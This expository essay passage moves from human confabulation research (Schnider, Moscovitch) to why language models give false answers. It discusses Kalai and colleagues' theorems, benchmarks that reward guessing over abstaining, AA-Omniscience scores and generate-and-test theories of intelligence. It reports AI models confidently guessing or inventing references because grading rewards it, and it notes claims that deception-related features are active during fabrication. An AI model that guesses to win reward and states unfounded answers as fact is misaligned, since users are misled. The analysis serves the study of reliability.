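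Performance on the test also improved as patients recovered. Schnider's group followed eight spontaneous confabulators over five years. Seven stopped confabulating and their test results returned to normal, while the eighth continued to confabulate and to fail the test. The sample is small, but changes within the same patient are better evidence than a difference between groups, which might differ in other ways.

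The confabulators' injuries overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, and their other injuries were in areas connected to it. This region became active in healthy people during the later runs. When healthy people correctly rejected a picture that was familiar only from an earlier run, electrical recordings of their brain activity differed from those for other pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Differences connected with recognising a picture came later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, infers that the brain filters out memories that do not concern the present before the person recognises what they are. A memory that gets past a damaged filter then feels current, which would explain why evidence and argument so rarely change these patients' minds. He advises hospital staff not to correct them constantly, since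 the mother can more easily accept that her baby has already been fed than that her baby is over 30.

Schnider thinks the filter developed from an older ability that other animals share. An animal that has learned to expect food after a signal stops expecting it when the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding part of the brain keep responding to the signal. Schnider's colleagues found a similar difficulty in patients who had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Confabulating patients learned this as well as other amnesic patients, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

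The same check can weaken temporarily in healthy people. They gave more false "yes" answers on a difficult version of the picture test after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

These results concern only one form of confabulation. Schnider himself notes that the test does not predict false words in memory tests, and that relatively few of the patients who confabulate in conversation have a faulty filter. The theory also does not explain why only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal injury confuse reality for long. It may not apply to Mr. K., who confabulated in reply to a question.

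### Moscovitch's strategic retrieval

Moscovitch attributes confabulation to a failure in a more deliberate process. In *Confabulation* he distinguishes associative retrieval, in which a cue brings back a memory more or less automatically, from strategic retrieval, in which a person searches for a memory and evaluates the result. Someone asked about a birthday dinner ten years ago may remember nothing at first. She might work out where she was living and whom she would have invited, until some detail brings back the evening. She would then check the memory against other things she knows, and search again if it did not fit.

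In Moscovitch's account, frontal damage impairs both the search of memory and the evaluation of what is retrieved. The impaired search explains why his patients' most common error was to give no answer, even when a suitable cue would have brought the memory back. Patients confabulate when they fail to reject a faulty result, as HW did when he claimed to have been married for four months. Moscovitch calls the later story about adoption a "secondary" confabulation because it explains away an inconsistency in the first.

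HW also once mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman, because they had just been discussing a friend who was one. A patient described by the psychologist Talland saw a painting of the sea in an examiner's office and began telling stories about his life as a sailor. In both cases, something in the conversation or the room brought an idea to mind, and the patient accepted it.

Moscovitch's main objection to theories that attribute confabulation to a confused sense of time is that patients also confabulate about history, geography and fairy tales. A patient who garbles a fairy tale has not misplaced an event in his own life, as the accountant may have done with an old meeting. Moscovitch also thinks that some fantastic stories are invented, not just wrongly assembled from memories. Schnider does not claim that his filter explains such cases.

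In 2006, Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues compared the two accounts using Schnider's repeated picture test and another test in which patients had to distinguish items they had seen from very similar new ones. According to Schnider's summary, some confabulating patients failed both. A fault in a filter that only separates past from present would not explain why they accepted the similar items, so the result suggests a broader problem with monitoring. But when the same patients fail both tests, the comparison cannot show which failure makes them confabulate.

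Schnider replies that the two tests produce different electrical responses in healthy brains, but accepts that both processes may contribute in some patients. He also says that his test may predict less well when researchers choose patients with a single cause of brain damage and do not match them for the severity of their amnesia. The two accounts are therefore partly about different patients. Schnider's account has better evidence for patients who act on their false beliefs, while Moscovitch's covers more kinds of false statement.

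*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* challenges the idea that brain damage destroys the ability to check memories. After about three weeks of treatment, patients in this trial confabulated much less, were more aware of their memory problems, and were less certain of the few confabulations that remained. A destroyed ability should not have returned so quickly. The researchers suggest that patients could still check their memories but did not, because no competing memory came to mind to make them doubt the first one. If so, an injury can stop people from checking by removing the doubt that normally prompts them to.

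### The same argument about language models

If human confabulation comes from a failed check, the resemblance that Hinton saw between people and chatbots may be superficial. Marcus disagrees with Hinton, arguing that human errors differ from chatbots' errors in kind and frequency. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things for reasons that include lying, misremembering, failing to think, taking drugs and suffering from mental disorders. Language models have no intentions or emotions. In his view, their errors arise because they cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, cannot reason reliably and never check the facts. Everything they produce, true or false, comes from the same statistical reconstruction of likely words.

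Hinton agrees that a single process produces both true and false statements in a model, but he holds that human memory works the same way, and the memory experiments largely support him. A shared origin for truth and error therefore does not distinguish models from people, though a missing check might. But Marcus's statement that models never check the facts is too strong for chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer. One reader replied under Marcus's post that a language model that confabulates can still be a useful part of a larger system if the system finds the right sources.

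The difference in frequency is harder to measure because error rates depend on the questions. Roediger and McDermott's word lists encouraged false recall, but people asked for a stranger's birthday would almost always say they did not know. Marcus has the better case on questions like the birthday one, where people recognise that they lack the information.

Marcus also argues that human error doesn't excuse machine error. He says the goal of artificial general intelligence is a machine that can reason and plan reliably about much of the world, and people's failings don't make a machine more reliable. This is correct, but Hinton's claim was about how chatbots work, and a system can be both humanlike and unreliable. Human error rates still matter to someone choosing between a person and a program for the same job.

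#### The "bullshit" argument

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject the comparison with patients. They dislike the word "confabulation" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a chatbot's output is false. They instead use "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether his statements are true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "soft" when the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth and "hard" when he also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, because their designers built them to produce text that resembles human writing.

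Pantsar and Fabry's objection to mental metaphors also applies to "bullshit". Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could have cared about the truth, and it is unclear what indifference means in a program that cannot care about anything. Lack of concern also doesn't make output unreliable, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth but its readings depend on the temperature.

Another reply to the bullshit argument is that when people or automatic tests reward a model for correct answers during training, its output comes to depend more on what is correct, whether or not the model cares. Defenders of the argument can answer that a rater rewards what seems correct, which is not always true. How well the output tracks the truth then depends on how good the raters and tests are, and the label "bullshit" does not help measure this.

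The argument does identify a difference from the clinical cases. A system that never had the ability to check is unlike HW, who tried to answer honestly but failed to reject a false memory. It is also unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, who can check what he says but does not bother.

### Whether a base model has a check to lose

A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, generates text token by token, with no separate step that checks whether the resulting statement is true. On this description, a base model that gives a false answer is working as its designers intended rather than showing a symptom of damage.

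A model could still check its output without a separate step for doing so. Schnider's filter suppresses irrelevant memories before the person recognises them, rather than reviewing finished statements. A neural network could do something similar while it computes the probabilities. If a prompt includes the sentence "Kalai was born in autumn", a competent base model should give "3 July" a lower probability. Pretraining favours this sort of consistency because most documents are consistent. But this only checks a statement against text, so it can't catch an error when neither the prompt nor the training data contains anything relevant.

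A base model's probabilities may also contain information about its ignorance that ordinary sampling discards. In the birthday example, a program that examined the probabilities of all the dates could detect that none stood out and decline to answer, but sampling keeps only one date. The patients in the treatment trial may similarly have had a working check that nothing prompted them to use. The comparison is loose, though, because a model can also spread its probability over many wordings of a well-supported answer, so a wide spread doesn't always indicate ignorance.

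To show that a model has a check in the clinical sense, researchers would need to find a component whose removal leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes it give more unfounded answers. The effect would correspond to the difference between amnesic patients who confabulate and those who do not. The internal signals by which some models recognise familiar names are one candidate.

Hirstein's conditions show where the analogy is weakest. DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday were ill-grounded, but nobody has shown that the model believed them or was confident of them. Its three different dates suggest that it gave no date a very high probability. The condition that the speaker should have known better is also hard to apply, because a base model has no executive process that would have stopped the answer if it had been working properly. The condition fits DeepSeek-V3 somewhat better,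 because it had been through post-training and was told to answer only if it knew.

The type of question matters too. Schnider's patients were wrong about where they were and what they had to do that day, but they were no more likely than other amnesic patients to answer questions about Princess Lolita, who does not exist. DeepSeek-V3 gave a date when it had no grounds for any date, which is closer to inventing a biography for Princess Lolita than to looking for a taxi that might have come on another day.

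Young children may be a better comparison for a base model than patients with brain damage, because children have yet to acquire the check that the patients have lost. According to Hirstein, young children are prone to reporting false memories, apparently because their prefrontal areas have not fully developed. A child's brain matures with age, but a base model changes only if someone trains it further, and what it learns about saying "I don't know" depends on which answers that training rewards.

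## The view that false answers are guesses that training rewards

Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argued in September 2025 that current training methods mostly teach models to guess rather than abstain. They proved that a base model must produce some errors even if it learns from error-free text. They argued that post-training leaves many of these errors in place because most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

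### The Is-It-Valid theorem

The proof connects generating with checking. It starts from an imaginary test in which half the strings come from the training text, all of them valid, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of errors. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem, is to label each string as valid or not.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string. It labels a string valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem relates the model's mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

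err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the proportion of the test that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates strings from above the threshold of 1/|E| and how often those strings occur in the training text.

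Suppose a model mislabels 10 per cent of a test on birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The model's generation error rate must then be at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − δ, or about 0.197 − δ. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid response, the fraction becomes 2/364 and the lower bound falls to about 0.195 − δ.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Half of the test consists of errors in equal proportions, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model labels a string valid only if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore generates each error that it labels valid at least twice as often as that error occurs in the test.

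The model can also label valid strings invalid. Suppose it makes only this mistake in the birthday example. The mislabelled strings make up 10 per cent of the test and, because only half the test is valid strings, 20 per cent of the training text. A calibrated model also generates strings below the threshold about 20 per cent of the time. Few of these can be valid, since the model gives each valid string below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors.

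For a person who never appears in the training text, the bound is almost exact. The best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 99.725 per cent, and the actual rate, 364/365, is 99.726 per cent.

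A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date and the model never does, δ is 1 and the lower bound on the model's error rate falls below zero. The theorem therefore constrains the error rate only for models with a small δ.

Pretraining tends to produce such models. If a model gave its high-probability strings too much probability overall, further training could easily reduce the penalty by scaling those probabilities down. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which this rescaling would change the penalty. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Those measurements come from a multiple-choice test rather than free generation, so they support the assumption only indirectly.

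### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already estimated how often base models make errors about arbitrary facts. These are facts, such as a person's birthday, that no one can work out from a general rule the way they can work out a sum.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about people the text mentions only once each. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the proportion of observations that have occurred exactly once. Here that proportion is two in ten, so about 20 per cent of further birthday statements should be about people missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces statements about missing people at about that rate, and nearly every date it gives for them is wrong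 because it has no information about their birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The errors need not involve those facts, which the model may have memorised. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how much the training text left out.

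The 2025 version of the theorem adds prompts and the option of abstaining. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the proportion of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and s at 0.20, the bound is about 0.18 − δ, slightly below the 20 per cent of the rule. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises every date it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest. In this example its error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound leaves little room for improvement without a loss of calibration.

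The original theorem required a regularity assumption, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker version of this assumption, in which an unseen statement's chance of being true may exceed the average by up to a chosen factor, and derives further lower bounds.

Kalai and Vempala's result explains only some false answers. Many everyday facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, may appear in the training data once or never. But a published article usually appears in many places, including indexes and its authors' web pages, so they see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The references that ChatGPT invented for Emsley must have had another cause, such as a model too small to store so many titles. The theorem also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic.

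Kalai and colleagues' broader theorem covers errors that come from a poor model rather than missing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" each time. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reached the correct answer of one without any new facts, by spelling the word letter by letter and counting the Ds.

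"Guess" is a poor description of some errors. A model that repeats a popular misconception may have strong but misleading evidence for it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) also says that an incorrect answer need not come from random guessing. The guessing view fits best when the model has almost no evidence for any particular answer, as with the birthday of an obscure person.

### How grading rewards a guess

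DeepSeek-V3 had already been post-trained when it produced the three birthdays, so the theorem about base models does not explain them by itself. Post-training can raise δ and teach the model to abstain. In a talk about the paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore give a separate reason why hallucinations persist, which is the way developers grade models.

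Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that picks a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining always earns zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale and may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

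Searching the web reduces errors, but benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would change little if the main benchmarks continue to reward guesses.

They propose that existing tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

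p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score of a model that is 60 per cent confident.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
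|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several national examinations in India use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The new element is stating the threshold in each prompt. When the penalty is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one may score higher, depending on the penalty's size. Stating the threshold means a single model can do best at every setting by changing when it abstains.

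The argument about incentives is sound as decision theory. The causal claim, that right-or-wrong benchmarks keep real models guessing, is weaker. Developers also train models on people's ratings and other signals, and Kalai and colleagues did not train two copies of a model with graders that differed only in how they treated abstention.

### Shameless guesses

Scott Alexander made a popular version of the argument in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026). At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions when he did not know the answer, but he never wrote "John Smith" when a history test asked who had negotiated a treaty, although the name, unlike a blank, had a tiny chance of being right. Nor did he make up a whole essay, with an invented source, about an invention he had not studied. He remembers that a classmate once did something similar in a presentation,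 and the embarrassment deterred everyone else.

Alexander argues that models lack this embarrassment. Over trillions of predictions, even a wild guess is occasionally right, and training strengthens whatever produced it. He concludes that the interesting question is why models sometimes decline to guess, and answers that companies reduce the guessing during post-training until they consider the rate acceptable. He also considers this a problem of alignment, the task of making a system pursue what its users want, because the model does what its training rewarded instead of giving the useful advice the user wanted.

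Alexander's account does not clearly distinguish the two stages of training. He writes that training rewards a correct guess and does not punish an incorrect one. That is true of right-or-wrong grading, but pretraining does penalise misplaced confidence. A model that does not know a date therefore does better by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates than by putting 90 per cent on one. During pretraining the model also does not choose between guessing and leaving a blank, because it only assigns probabilities.

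Alexander adds that researchers have found that features related to deception are active inside models while they make things up, and he infers that the model knows its answer is unlikely. If so, a confabulating model would differ from Roediger and McDermott's students, who thought they remembered the missing word. The inference depends on what those features mean, and Alexander dropped an earlier title that called the false answers lies, since the model has no better answer to conceal.

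Incentives affect healthy people. Readers made fewer errors in retelling Bartlett's story when Gauld and Stephenson pressed them to be accurate. The view explains less about patients with brain damage. Schnider's confabulating patients were no more inclined than other amnesic patients to answer questions about things that do not exist, although they faced no penalty for guessing. A reward for guessing also would not explain why one patient, a tax accountant, left the hospital to look for a taxi.

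### Whether generalising requires error or lost variety

A more fundamental objection is that better grading cannot fully solve the problem, because any system that goes beyond its examples must either make errors or give up some of the valid things it could say. Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalized this question in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

In their model, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each example, an algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs is valid.

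Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can learn to generate valid strings for any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Angluin had shown in the 1980s that identifying the adversary's language from such examples is often impossible, so generating valid strings is easier than learning exactly which strings are valid. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm stays correct by drawing on narrower and narrower sets of strings, and for some languages its output covers a vanishing share of the valid ones.

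An invented example shows why variety is difficult. Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one. After a million examples, 7 has not appeared. It may be the invalid number, or the adversary may be keeping it for later, and no finite number of examples without 7 can show which. A system that must list every remaining valid number therefore risks an error if it includes 7 and an omission if it leaves 7 out.

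Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved results of this kind in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), for examples that arrive at random rather than being chosen by an adversary. They call the loss of variety "mode collapse", a term for generators that repeat a few types of output. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) then concluded that the tension is inherent under every formal definition of breadth, or variety, used in earlier work.

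Those definitions were demanding, and the conflict is milder if the system need not produce a complete list. In the example, a system could output one new number at a time, always the smallest that neither it nor the adversary had used. It would output the invalid number at most once, and its output and the adversary's examples would together cover every valid number. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei proved that, for any countable collection, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still generate a positive fraction of the valid strings. They later raised the guaranteed fraction to one half, which is the best possible in the worst case because the algorithm may not repeat the adversary's examples.

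However, an average can hide local gaps. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), for some countable collections of languages, every generator that eventually produces only valid output must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language thinly covered. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still treats how much breadth is compatible with validity as the central question.

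Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, consider algorithms that make errors forever but at a limited rate, measured as the long-run proportion of steps with an error. For every rate above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest an algorithm can achieve. For one collection, an adversary can prevent any algorithm from producing even one correct string. For every countable collection, however, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

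The difference matters because every collection that forces permanent errors is uncountable. The languages that can be specified in a finite text, including by a rule that a computer program can apply, form a countable collection, so the uncountable ones must contain some languages that no finite text could describe. The results by Panigrahi and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that practical systems must err at some fixed rate. The positive results offer little practical reassurance either, since a finite number of errors can be enormous, and the algorithm receives no signal when it has made its last one.

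All these theorems also assume that the system sees only valid examples, with none marked as errors, and must output a string at every step. If it could abstain, it might decline to judge 7. It would then never be wrong about 7, but it would also give up an answer it could otherwise have given. Some variety is still lost this way, though abstaining is more honest than silently leaving 7 out.

An external check can avoid both problems. In the example, if the system could ask someone whether 7 is valid, it could check every number before offering it, and the difficulty would disappear. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* suggests studying what information beyond valid examples would let a generator achieve both aims. Kalai and colleagues point to a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke, Kalai and others that asks a source, such as a human expert, about validity. It needs a reasonable amount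 of data but too much computation to be practical. They also describe a simpler system that makes no errors. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Its variety is small, but anyone can extend it by adding checked answers.

### What current models do

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, used a language model to write the questions from academic and industry sources. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts a point and an abstention scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The one-point deduction is the proposed penalty at a threshold of 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

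When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44 on the same version of the test. A revised version from October 2026 drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' ranking for the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

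Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 per cent in spring 2026, so when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. As karozieminski explains in a newsletter post, the rate does not mean that 86 per cent of its answers were wrong. The published figures allow a rough calculation of what each model did with every 100 questions.

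| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | v1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

In April, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test but came third on net score. Claude Fable 5.1 now has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score because it gives far fewer wrong answers. Grading answers only as right or wrong would put Fable ahead. If each model's answers stayed the same under other penalties, Carbon would lead whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about half a point. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, Carbon would have about 17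 points and Fable about −130. Either model might abstain more often if told of the higher penalty, so these may not be the best scores it could get.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54. It loses most of its missing points by abstaining, and about 93 per cent of its definite answers are right, so a user who can look up the unanswered questions elsewhere may find it more reliable than the net score suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recall, which is true of how much they can answer.

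A low hallucination rate is also not enough by itself, because a system can avoid errors by answering little. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original test was 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not near the top of the accuracy ranking. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4 per cent, but since its net score ranks no higher than third, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

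Other tests show the same mixture of knowledge and guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reproduces Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on 100 difficult factual questions, answered without web search. The model was right on 60.1 per cent and unsure on 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right on 41 per cent.

The large difference between Carbon and Fable is good evidence that a knowledgeable model need not guess at nearly every opportunity. It is weaker evidence about why GPT-5.5 guessed so often, because the models differ in many ways besides how their answers were graded in training. Errors in the tests add some uncertainty too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* notes that an exact-match grader can mark a correct answer wrong if the reference list omits it.

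### What the view implies about intelligence

The guessing view does not depend on whether every output is a construction. The Is-It-Valid theorem applies to any procedure that assigns probabilities to strings, however it arrives at them. A base model that retrieved its text would be subject to the same bound if its probabilities matched the training distribution equally well.

This view gives less support to the claim that an intelligent system must produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, because a system with other goals can abstain. Useful systems will still make some errors, since few questions can be answered with complete certainty. If a perfectly calibrated model answers whenever its confidence exceeds 90 per cent, up to a tenth of its answers can be wrong. Its developers could reduce that proportion by raising the threshold,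 but the model would then leave more questions unanswered. People therefore choose how much error to accept in exchange for answers, and they should accept less for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

This view also doesn't imply that false answers are a sign of intelligence. Kalai and Vempala observe that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately, but it would be ideal because of the quality of its probabilities. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a clever model and a poor one both have reason to guess. The clever model can tell which of its guesses are likely to be right, so it can also abstain on the other questions.

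## The view that intelligence is generation joined to selection

Suppose a registry office will confirm or reject any date proposed as Kalai's birthday. A program with no information about the birthday can find it by guessing among the 365 possible dates, without repeats, until the registry confirms one. This takes 183 guesses on average. Each guess is as unfounded as the three that DeepSeek-V3 gave, but the program still finds the birthday because the registry rejects every wrong date.

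Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists think that all intelligence consists, roughly, of generating unfounded ideas and selecting among them, which turns a few into knowledge. A mind that never generated such ideas would have nothing new to select from.

### Conjectures, variations and searches

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that scientific theories begin as guesses, and that a guess should be judged by whether it rules something out and survives attempts to refute it, not by its source. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend about twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and a result near Newton's value would have counted against Einstein's theory.

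Einstein's theory passed, but Popper held that passing a test never proves a theory, because a later test may refute it. He would therefore have rejected the strong claim that passing selection proves a guess true. No finite number of observations can prove a general law, although a registry can be used to confirm a single fact such as a birthday.

The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea from science to perception and everyday thought in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that gains in knowledge require a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. In biological evolution, these are mutation, survival and inheritance.

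Campbell called variations "blind" when they are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed. Blind search need not be random. Bown's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* compares it to a radar, which sweeps in a regular circle regardless of where objects are.

Campbell argued that people seldom seem to search blindly because they have substitutes for physical trial and error. An animal that can't see finds obstacles by bumping into them. One that can see finds them without moving, and a person who remembers the area can try out routes in imagination. Each substitute avoids trials that take effort or risk injury, but in Campbell's account, earlier blind variation and selection produced the substitutes.

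Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, turned the idea into a method that a computer could run, called "generate and test". In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. For the equation 3x + 5 = x + 17, a program could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reached 6. With algebra, it could find 6 without any wrong attempts. Newell and Simon concluded that a system shows its intelligence by how much search it avoids, so they gave blind variation less credit than Campbell did.

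### Babble and Prune

A blogger who writes as alkjash popularized the idea in "Babble" and "Prune", two posts from January 2018. The *Babble and Prune* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, treats their series as the main starting point. Babble produces many more thoughts than a person needs, using only a weak filter, and Prune chooses among them with a strict one. According to alkjash, people who read much more than they write often have a filter too strict for their generator, so everything they think of saying seems worthless and they stay silent.

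His main biological example is weak. He wrote that infants start out able to produce the sounds of every language and gradually drop the ones they don't need, but babbling uses a fairly small set of sounds from the start. Werker and Tees did find a similar loss in hearing, reporting in *Cross-Language Speech Perception* (1984) that infants lost the ability to distinguish some foreign sounds during their first year.

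Readers of the posts suggested that the generator gradually learns from the filter, and alkjash agreed. A beginner at chess may think of a move, notice that it loses the queen, and reject it. After enough games, such moves rarely come to mind, because rejecting them has taught her to generate better ones.

Some AI systems learn this way while they work on a problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts systems that keep the language model fixed throughout a search with TTT-Discover, which adjusts the model's weights to suit the problem. A fixed model can benefit from earlier tests only through the stored candidates that the system shows it again.

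### Models that daydream

In 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed applying the same idea to a language model that has no task. *LLM Daydreaming* describes a loop that picks two stored concepts at random and prompts a model to look for a non-obvious connection between them. A second prompt has a model act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, so they can be picked in later pairs.

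A store of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs, and each new concept adds another 10,000. Almost all of these pairs are useless, so Gwern expects most of the computing to be wasted. He calls this overhead the "daydreaming tax" and roughly guesses that it is at most 20 times the computing that ordinary use takes.

Gwern began from the observation that language models had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough, but that observation is now out of date. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports, for example, that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a longstanding open problem about paths through a type of network. This result is little evidence for or against Gwern's loop, because Knuth chose the problem and Gwern was interested in connections that nobody had thought to ask about.

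The proposed critic is also only an internal check if the same model generates and judges the ideas, so a coherent but false idea could score well. Gwern called the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asked whether an outside authority should review ideas before the system stores them. The next three cases all use an external check.

### Proteins from network hallucination

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) designed new proteins with trRosetta, a neural network trained to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They borrowed the word "hallucination" from work with Google's DeepDream, a program that alters a picture until a network more strongly recognises something in it, such as a face.

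They started with random sequences of 100 amino acids. Such a sequence has almost no chance of folding into a definite shape, and the network's predictions for it were correspondingly vague. At each step, a program changed one randomly chosen amino acid and ran the network again. It then measured how far the predicted distances between parts of the chain had moved from an uninformative background prediction, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

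D = Σ p(d) · ln( p(d) / q(d) )

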